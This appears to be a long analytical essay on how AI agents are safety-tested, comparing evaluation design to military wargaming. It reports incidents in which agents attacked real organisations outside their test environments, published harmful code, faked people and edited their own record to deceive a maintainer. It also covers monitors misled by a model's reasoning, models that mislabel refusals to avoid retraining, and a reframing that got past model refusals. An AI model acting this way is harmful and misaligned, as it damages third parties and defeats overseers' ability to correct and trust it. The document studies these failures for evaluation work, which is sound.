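A common remedy is to break the game into separate episodes, each with its own prepared starting point. This gets everyone to the final phase on schedule, but Rubel says it mostly turns the event into a discussion in which nothing military happens. He preferred to let some games end before they had met all their objectives and to schedule a later game to continue them, because finishing on time doesn't make bad results useful.

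Agent evaluators make a similar jump when they start an agent halfway through a task and give it an invented history of its own earlier actions. This lets them test a rare situation easily, but a careful agent might never have reached it, and a reckless one might have done its damage earlier, in the part that the tester wrote. The result applies to agents that have reached that point, and the tester still needs to find out how often agents would get there.

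A cap on steps limits more directly how far an agent can go wrong. Voroshilov allowed the main model 120 steps per run but cut this to 40 when repeating the test with GPT-4o, to save money. Both GPT-4o runs hit the cap. In one, the agent had emailed 28 people it should not have and was still sending. In the other, it had just said it meant to widen its search further. Voroshilov labels such runs "censored", the statistical term for observations that stop before the event is over, and treats 28 as a minimum.

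The manager complained only when the agent reported that it had finished. In ten runs with no complaints, the agent never widened its audience. A tester who ended each run at the agent's first "done" would therefore have seen only this good behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute found that budget caps also lower scores in tests of skill. Kirgis and colleagues point out that whether a tight budget counts as a flaw depends on the claim. It undermines the claim that "this model cannot break into that system". A tester can still claim that "this model, with this harness and this budget, did not break in", but that may not be much help in predicting what an attacker with more money could do.

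### Simulated people and simulated worlds

Many agent tests need someone for the agent to deal with, and human volunteers are slow and expensive. In τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an AI model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's shopping tasks to compare simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

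Agents' success rates moved by up to nine percentage points when the researchers changed only the model that played the customer. Tests with simulated customers also underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately. Agents also failed in different ways with real people than with simulated ones. This matters more to a safety tester than the nine-point change, because a failure that only real customers provoke will not appear in the simulation no matter how many times the tester runs it.

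Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports that the simulated customers were more polite than real people and asked more questions. Their politeness could hide faults in an agent, such as a tendency to give improper refunds when a customer shouts.

Some testers avoid the problem by scripting the people the agent talks to. In Voroshilov's test, the manager answered the agent's questions with one of five fixed replies, such as telling it to use its own judgement. This kept the runs comparable and prevented the manager from accidentally giving permission, but it also meant that nobody in the simulated firm could say no. A real firm of that size has a compliance consultant, if only for a couple of days a month, and an agent that asked the right person might stop. The 13 violations in 15 runs therefore only show how the agent behaves when every question gets a noncommittal reply.

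In OccuBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, an AI model simulates the agent's entire environment. It receives each of the agent's commands and makes up the reply that a hospital's or shop's computer system would give, keeping track of what has happened so far. This lets testers cover jobs for which no public test system exists, such as monitoring a nuclear reactor. The researchers ran the same eight agents with three models as the simulator. The agents completed an average of 67.9% of tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2, which was itself the best of the agents.

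The researchers traced three of the failures under GPT-5.2, all by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that had passed the same tasks under Gemini. In the first task, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two more empty rooms, the agent used one of them, and the scoring rules marked this wrong. In a task about handing over an urgent support ticket, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off the staff list, so the agent picked a manager. In the third, it refused a refund because the return period had expired, although the task's authors had specified no such check. (The order record did mention a 30-day return period, so the refusal was arguably sensible. It just didn't belong to the world that the authors thought they had built.)

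Here the inventions made a competent agent fail, but they could also hide misconduct. If the refused refund had been fraudulent and the agent had tried to issue it, the same made-up rule would have blocked it, and a tester who looked only at the final state would have seen no fraudulent refund.

Hu and colleagues argue that a capable simulator still gives reliable rankings. Of the 28 pairs of agents, 24 came out in the same order whether Gemini or Qwen was the simulator, and the agents in the other four pairs had similar scores. That is good enough for choosing between products, but a safety tester usually wants to know how often something happens, which a ranking does not show. Gemini also had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to check that the tasks were solvable.

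### The reachability check

Safety testers could copy the way capability testers screen tasks. Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues ran it several times, with and without a prepared plan, and dropped it if no run succeeded. They also dropped tasks that every run solved, because such tasks cannot distinguish a good agent from a poor one. Safety testers are more likely to see a pass by every agent as good news than as a reason to drop the test.

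A reachability check is a demonstration, before testing starts, that the failure can actually occur in the environment. Epstein has proposed something close to it under the name "survivability audit". His concern is a harness that pushes the agent into bad behaviour, so he asks testers to show that it could have taken another path. The same demonstration is needed when the environment keeps the agent out of trouble. For the marketing emails, a full check could go like this:

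1. Define the failure as an event that a log can record. "Treats contacts improperly" is too vague. "Sends a marketing email to a person with no recorded consent" will do.
2. List what the agent needs in order to do it. Here that means a record of such a person, a search that returns it, a working email tool, enough steps, and some reason to be tempted.
3. Commit the failure by hand, with the agent's own tools, permissions and step limit. Using an administrator's account would prove nothing. Anyone who had tried this in Voroshilov's pilot would have discovered that the forbidden contacts never came up.
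4. Follow the event all the way to the final results. Voroshilov's summary table at first left out one of the rules under test, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros.
5. Order a model to commit the failure under test conditions, and try a different model if the first refuses. A person who built the sandbox may know a way through that no agent would find.
6. Confirm that the agent can also do the job properly, then run a dummy agent that does nothing. Caban cites a review of ten benchmarks in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline-booking tasks.
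7. During the real test, record in how many runs the agent reached a point where it could have failed. Repeat the earlier steps whenever somebody changes the tools, the data or the model that plays the world.

Much of this can be automated. After the pilot, Voroshilov wrote a script of 15 checks that retests each repaired fault before any new run.

The check starts by naming a failure, so it cannot help with one that nobody has thought of. It also shows only that the failure is possible. An opening may be so obscure that no agent would find it in the time allowed, which is why the count of real opportunities in the last step matters. If the tester makes the opening very obvious, the agent may recognise it as a trap.

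### What 100 clean runs are worth

Suppose an agent completes 100 runs without a violation. If the violation was impossible, the tester has learned nothing about whether the agent would commit it, because even a reckless agent would have produced 100 clean runs.

Now suppose that each run gave the agent a real opportunity to commit a violation, and that the runs were independent. If the chance of a violation in any one run is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100. For a p of 3%, this is 0.97^100, or about 0.048, and it is even lower for a worse agent. A tester who sees no violations in 100 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%.

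This calculation depends on the number of opportunities to fail. If the agent reached the critical point in only 20 of the 100 runs, the tester has 20 observations.

| Runs with a real opportunity, all clean | Upper limit on the violation rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The row for ten runs applies to Voroshilov's tests without pressure. The agent never widened its audience in those tests, but an agent that goes wrong a quarter of the time could produce the same result.

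More test runs can't push an unsafe agent's chance of a clean record below the chance that the environment makes the violation impossible. Suppose an agent would commit a violation at one opportunity in ten, and the tester sees a 10% chance that the sandbox makes the violation impossible. If the sandbox works, the agent's chance of a clean record over 100 runs is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. If the sandbox is faulty, a clean record is certain. The overall chance of a clean record is therefore about 10%, and it would still be about 10% after 10,000 runs. An afternoon spent on a reachability check could reduce it considerably.

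Even a sound limit applies only to the situation tested. We can learn a lot about a scenario by running it a hundred times, but rather little about the next one. Voroshilov's agent went from a few violations in 15 runs to 13 when one sentence about who should receive the email was removed from its instructions.

### A sandbox weakened on purpose

Testers can also give the agent a way to fail, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened so that a model could get at credentials and files outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used such credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

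The figure for Mythos 5 helps readers interpret the others because it shows that there was a way out and that an AI model could find and use it. If the models faced the same scenarios, the lack of a way out can't explain why Mythos 5.2 scored so much lower. From the 3.1% alone, a reader could not have told whether the model was restrained or the sandbox was still hard to escape. Chemists similarly run a sample known to contain the substance they are looking for alongside the one they are testing.

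The choice of model helps too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to prevent misuse. A test of Fable might partly have measured those safeguards.

These percentages measure how often a model breaks out when a weakness is present, and Anthropic supplied the weakness. Forecasting break-outs from real systems would require multiplying the percentages by how often real systems have such a weakness. If one deployment in 1,000 did, and the models behaved as they had in the test, there would be about 31 break-outs per million deployments for Mythos 5.2 and 390 for Mythos 5. Nobody has a good figure for how common such weaknesses are, and the models may behave differently if they suspect that a weakness was left there to test them.

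Deliberate weaknesses in a test environment are safe only if the environment is properly isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers incidents in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into systems belonging to real organisations.

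## Agents that believe they are in a test

Anthropic's prompts had told the models in those incidents that they were in a simulation, and most of the models kept reasoning as though that were true after they had reached real companies. Wargamers see a milder version of this in human players, who take different risks when they think "this is only an exercise", although they are nearly always right that it is one.

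### Players who know it is a game

A wargame needs players who accept premises they know are false. Blue's commander in the convoy game has to treat a counter as an escort ship and accept that no ally will send help, because the designers left the allies out. Wargamers say a player who keeps disputing such premises is "fighting the scenario", and a director usually cuts the argument short so play can start. But players who accept everything stop noticing when something in the game is wrong, and would never have exposed the old rule about night flying.

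Players also know that nobody will drown if they lose a ship, so they may gamble with a fleet that they would protect in a war. But the game can affect their careers, so junior officers are cautious in front of an admiral. The same officer can be too bold toward the enemy and too timid in front of the admiral, and an analyst can't tell from the moves alone which influence was stronger.

Armed forces take care that nobody mistakes a real event for part of an exercise. British troops begin a radio message with "no duff" when it concerns something real, such as an injury. AI agents have no such convention, and staged and real events both reach them as text through the same tools.

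### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

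All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a made-up company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and otherwise set no limits on where Claude could look. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither knew they were connected.

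In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but attacked it anyway, taking user data and, in one run, deleting a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it, and the model gained access to a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. A third model, used for internal research, broke into another company's system but stopped when it realised that the company was not part of the exercise.

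Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models something false, and they had believed it, "arguably reasonably". It contrasted this with the OpenAI case, in which the models had broken out of a sealed environment, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

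In August, staff found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. They were gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that both companies had asked to review their incidents. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

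### Why Anthropic changed its mind

By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming the models as well as the security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Its September assessment calls the models' two faults biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

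Most of the new evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the replies that the original had received from the systems it was using during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. The original had clearly recognised the replies as real in about 1% of its actions, described them as part of the simulation in 72%, and not addressed whether they were real in 27%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers asked the copies directly while the original was working on a task. That could explain why the original so often didn't address the question, but not why it so often mistook real replies for simulated ones.

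The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the harmful software, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. Some 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, and it fell to nearly zero before the model published the software, even though evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers promised that its operators would not read the reply, and in 13% when they did not.

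In another experiment, researchers edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, then reran the model from there. With stronger signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. It gave up its planned route only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of reruns.

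Believing that a computer is probably simulated is a poor excuse for attacking one that might be somebody's, though a defender of the July verdict could argue that the model acted on what it thought more likely. Mythos 5 sometimes admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%, and the researchers then asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of those cases, it took back the admission and said everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in 7%.

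Reruns also make the research model's good behaviour look less reassuring. Anthropic had seen the model back off once and had taken this as a possible sign that newer models were improving. But in reruns from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

A flaw in the test caused some of the recklessness. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer finish, and tried to abort, but an error in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to complete the task and broke into an outsider's systems. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to quit without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

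Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may lean toward believing it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released the version without these exercises, which employees found more usable and which had only slightly worse alignment scores, within the normal variation between training runs. The company now calls that choice a mistake, though it had little reason to think so from its tests at the time.

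### What the missing barrier revealed

If the sandbox had been sealed as intended, no outsider would have been harmed, but Anthropic would have known less about its models. The models would have had nobody real to attack, so their runs would have looked like ordinary attempts at a hard exercise. The failure became visible because a constraint was accidentally missing, the reverse of the faults a reachability check is meant to catch. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the problem. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits.

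The incidents are a poor guide to how often this happens. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but many of the other runs may have had no open connection or given the agent no reason to look beyond its target.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month, and its *Incident Report* provides a better denominator. It covers 122 runs by seven models, all with internet access that AISI had deliberately enabled so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human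 reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had opened the network on purpose, so a misconfigured network does not explain this behaviour. A faulty prompt may have contributed, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### What outsiders paid

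The officers who lost a fleet in Millennium Challenge were willing participants, and their ships were simulated. In July 2026, agents read people's data, altered their records and tried to deceive them, all without their consent. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. However useful the evidence was, it would have been wrong for a tester to obtain it this way deliberately.

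Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, dated 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to press reports that month. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

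UK AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests while they run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was no longer the institute's standard by then.

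### Testing without the real internet

Closing the internet connection makes tests less realistic in two ways. A real attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent that can't will score below its true ability. A sealed test also has no strangers, unexpected obstacles or other people's property, so it can't show whether an agent respects them. Organisers of live military exercises make similar compromises, such as the fixed shipping lanes that distorted the naval battle in Millennium Challenge.

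A partial solution is to allow only the connections that the task needs. AISI is building such controls into its simulated networks and now expects testers to justify internet access each time. Limited access restores much of the realism of a capability test, since the agent can still fetch its tools. It adds little realism to a propensity test, because the agent still encounters almost no one it could harm.

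Clearer prompts help as well. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to write "You should not access the internet" and to avoid "You do not have internet access". If the agent is connected to the internet by mistake, the instruction still holds, but the factual claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to misread what it sees. The partners must also list which targets are allowed and confirm that the task is solvable. However, a test with explicit limits shows whether the agent obeys them, but not what it does when its user forgets to set any, as users often will.

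The most obvious replacement for the real internet is a fake one. Anthropic built one for a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise that couldn't be solved within its limits, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs respectively. A simulation can therefore reproduce the behaviour without hurting anyone. But in every harmful run, the model had concluded, this time correctly, that the systems or the people in them were fake. Anthropic can't easily tell how much of the 31% is due to bad judgement and how much to a correct guess. It suspects that some of its simulations are recognisable as fake, for example because messages from simulated people read as if an AI had written them.

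Better simulations would help, but agents can also mistake the real world for a simulation. During the July incidents, the research model took an implausibly fast reply and a missing file as signs of a simulation while it was connected to the real internet. Even a perfect copy of the internet would contain oddities like these, and a model could use them as an excuse to treat its situation as simulated.

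Evaluators can also monitor agents doing real work, as Anthropic now does for nearly all its internal use of agents. This avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but unless a monitor blocks a harmful action first, the agent may already have done some damage by the time the evidence arrives. Monitors can also be misled. One of Anthropic's, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the July incident because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about half.

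### Why suspicion can make an agent careful or reckless

An agent that thinks nothing around it is real has less reason to hold back, while one that thinks somebody is grading its conduct has more. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) call these beliefs simulation awareness and evaluation awareness. They point out that simulation awareness can make a test overstate misbehaviour and that evaluation awareness can make a test understate it. Wargame players can behave in much the same way, as when an admiral gambles with a fleet that exists only on paper or a junior officer plays timidly because somebody is judging him.

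A capture-the-flag exercise rewards breaking in, and its prompt openly states that it is an exercise. An agent can know both facts without suspecting that the testers actually want to see whether it leaves bystanders alone.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether they would attack people unconnected with the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

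OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, but that figure may overstate how often it would do so with real people at stake, because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that the replies from its tools were fabricated. A league table that put Mythos 5.1 far above GPT-6 Astra could mislead, since the figure for Mythos 5.1 may instead be too low.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the agent has said that it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 said that people were part of a simulation, but they turned out to be real.

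### How often agents suspect a test

In 2025, Anthropic withheld some findings on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Such evaluation awareness has become more common since. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

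Anthropic reports that awareness of a test appeared to influence something Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator examines the model's internal activity in each transcript, a judge scores the result from 1 to 10, and the figure counts transcripts that score 6 or more. It does not measure how often a model considers that it may be in a test, since a model can do that without acting on it.

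OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports the same trend, with more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can keep other things out of its written reasoning may also be able to keep out its suspicions of being tested, so searching the reasoning for those suspicions may undercount awareness. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour.

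If an agent often suspects it is being tested, few of its runs may be usable as evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs of a safety test without a violation, but suspects an alignment test in 96 of them. If only the other four show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is 53%, compared with 3% if all 100 runs were usable.

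This way of counting is deliberately pessimistic, because a suspicious agent may behave exactly as it would otherwise. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". If a model did so, its suspicions would not distort the test. How often agents suspect a test therefore matters less than how the suspicion changes their behavior, and cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 offers almost no estimate of the size or direction of that change.

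### Changing what the agent believes

Testers can estimate how an agent's belief that it is in a test affects its behaviour by changing its apparent situation and leaving the rest of the transcript alone. If the behaviour changes, the information mattered, at least at that point in that transcript. The method doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own motives. Wargamers can't use it, because a human player who replays a decision remembers the first attempt.

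Rerunning transcripts with added evidence was most useful for distinguishing between models that had all seemed to make the same mistake. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which acted against the company in 69% of reruns with the original transcript and 67% with an added record showing that the business was several years old. The rate fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. It fell to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed that it had permission, so it needs to learn to check.

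The research model backed off in every rerun when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and in none when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated. Better recognition of real systems might therefore have prevented much of what it did. It would probably have helped less with Mythos 5, which often carried on after writing that its target might be real.

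These experiments can't show what a model believed during the original run, or whether "belief" is the right word. Inserting words into a model's reasoning shows only how it acts after those words, and the hard part may be getting it to reach them by itself. The position of a reminder also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. A tester who tried only the first position would have overestimated the reminder's effect.

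Järviniemi and colleagues extended the method on the AISI incident by adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work. Each piece indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

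The model's answers to direct questions therefore poorly predicted its behaviour, so interviews can mislead anyone testing an agent's values. Opus 5 and four other models showed the same gap between answers and behaviour, to varying degrees. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulated replies too often for its behaviour to be informative.

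## How much freedom the red team should have

Testers can change what an agent believes by editing a transcript. They also decide what the agent can do, and developers decide what the testers can do. Either decision can determine the result of an evaluation in advance, because either the tester or the model under test can play Red.

### What a red team is free to do

A sponsor can grant Red some freedoms and withhold others. It can let Red pick its own target or assign one. It can let Red choose its methods and timing, within a budget of people, weapons or computing power. It can also decide whether Red must stop after its first success and whether Red can tell anyone what happened after the game. Van Riper lost most of these freedoms within days, but he still wrote his report.

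Sullivan (2024), a civilian intelligence officer with the US Army, has commanded Red in nine wargames. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, he describes a game that was decided by Red's choice of target. A large American force was crossing an ocean to retake territory. Red mainly attacked the amphibious ships, which can land troops on an open beach, and stopped them from arriving. The remaining transports needed a working port. If Red had followed a script that specified only an attack on the fleet, Blue might have lost as many ships and still been able to land.

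Stopping at the first success saves time, but it hides how serious the success was. If a tester persuades an agent to reveal a password and the organisers end the run there, nobody learns what the password would have opened. (On a live network, that may still be the right place to stop.)

Following Micah Zenko, Sullivan says the sponsor has to accept that it may have a weakness, recruit the best Red it can find, and let Red report its findings with complete honesty. Sullivan also says wargaming is full of stories about Blue dismissing Red's moves as cheating or as something that "would never happen".

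More freedom can make a test less informative. Weuve and colleagues mention a naval officer who noticed that the computer in a training game switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns when missiles were approaching. He kept his radars off until the turns got shorter, then switched them on and shot at the missiles. No real enemy gives that warning, so his success was weak evidence about air defence. AI agents find bugs like this too. Whether a tester should forbid the trick or write it up depends on the objective, since it would be a useful finding for someone looking for holes in the software.

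### Two ways to play the enemy badly

Weuve and colleagues, following Perla, name two errors in playing Red. One is mirror-imaging, in which Red's players think and fight like their own side. The other is following the enemy's accepted doctrine too rigidly. They recommend special preparation for Red's players.

Sullivan gives an example of the first error from China, where the navy calls its own side Red and the Americans Blue. Rear Admiral Shen Jinlong, who later commanded the navy, complained that the two sides in its games "were like twins", with the same organisation, equipment and operational thinking. The navy set up a centre in Nanjing whose staff learn to think like American commanders.

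The second error is to have Red do only what the enemy's manuals prescribe. This is tempting because it looks like expertise, but such a Red is easy to defend against, and Blue has probably read the manuals. Sullivan says Red must know the doctrine and then turn it into a campaign, which takes judgement. It can be hard to tell good judgement from playing out of character, which is what Kernan accused Van Riper of doing.

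Red can also be too good. Observers from the Office of the Secretary of Defense once asked Sullivan how much better his team was than the real enemy would be. He said it probably was better, because it understood Blue as well as it understood Red. Red's players fight the same imaginary war repeatedly, while many of Blue's players meet it for the first time. This practice helps Red find weaknesses, but it makes Blue's defeat a poor forecast of how Blue would do against the real enemy. Similarly, an automated attacker that has tried thousands of prompts on one model may find a real vulnerability that an ordinary user would almost never trigger.

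### An AI plays Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame to test its AI-run Red team rather than its human players. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia run by an off-the-shelf model, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0.

The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of five turns, the NATO players had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority, and the model then produced a single Russian decision. Its prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, the greatest to Putin's regime, and set a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The weights could shift during play. For example, the defence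 ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. A gamemaster checked the model's decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model's play coherent and its tendency to use deniable pressure realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and began covert operations underwater. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

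The experts also found the model's Russia too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, and one expert remarked that the Kremlin's behaviour isn't always "logical and measured". Some participants felt that the model applied pressure whatever NATO did. It also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland, and cited a maritime safety convention for a kind of zone that the convention does not provide for.

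Wolfe traces much of the caution to the prompt, which penalized escalation and gave no weight to humiliation or brinkmanship. The model was free to choose any action, but the scoring made some choices much more likely. The absence of nuclear threats is therefore weak evidence about how the model would play Russia under another prompt, and even weaker evidence about Russia itself. The model also seems to have made both of the errors in playing Red. It behaved like an orderly bureaucracy of no particular country, and it escalated step by step, as if following a manual.

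The experts could judge only whether the play looked Russian to them. Wolfe concedes that the play's accuracy is inherently difficult to check, and no human Red team played the same scenario for comparison.

### What outside testers can do

Unlike a wargamer playing Red, who controls his own forces, outside testers of AI depend on a company for the system they are testing, and this limits them in several ways.

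Red teams usually can't see how a company trained the model they are testing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran simulated nuclear crises between AI models and suspected that OpenAI's training had given GPT-5.2 a restraint that a deadline could override. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this without details of the training.

The company may also update the model halfway through a study. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest either working closely with developers or storing models on the testers' own computers. A stored model stays the same for as long as the testers need it, but they can't store the most advanced models, which may be the ones officials use. Time is less of a problem than with human players, since testers can run hundreds of AI games in hours.

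A model's safeguards restrict the methods testers can use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked models directly whether to launch nuclear weapons, and several refused to answer, particularly Claude Sonnet. The paper then presented the decision as a move in a board game, and all nine models played. The new framing let the experiment continue but changed what it tested. The refusals may have been the more useful result for anyone worried about an AI adviser to a government. Testers can have the safeguards removed if the developer cooperates, as the UK AI Security Institute has done for hacking tests.

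Payne published his code and full results online. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) released every transcript from the experiments in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, including many in which Claude models behaved badly. Their team included Anthropic staff and outsiders, one of them from the UK institute, and Anthropic published the study on its own blog. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a red team with permission to publish has less freedom than one with a right to publish, and the difference matters most when the company objects. The institute's report on its own July incident, which mostly concerned Mythos 5, is better evidence that a public body can publish unwelcome findings.

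Automated testers also need limits when they are measuring what a model does without being asked, though not when they are searching for any possible failure. Lynch and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor plays everyone the tested model meets. In one scenario, the model is an office assistant that discovers its company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The researchers forbade the auditor to suggest or hint at telling outsiders, because otherwise a leak might have shown only that the model was following the auditor's hint. Earlier versions with a more active human go-between had produced more leaks from Claude Opus 4.5.

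### Forced choices and missing exits

When the tested model plays Red, the designers can steer it without forbidding anything. They can give it a goal in the prompt, leave the sensible option off its list of choices, or write a scenario in which every harmless action fails.

Lynch and colleagues tested how leaving out an option affects what models do. Models read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. They had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". The right label was always "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Many Claude models gave the wrong label. The researchers then added a third option, declining to label.

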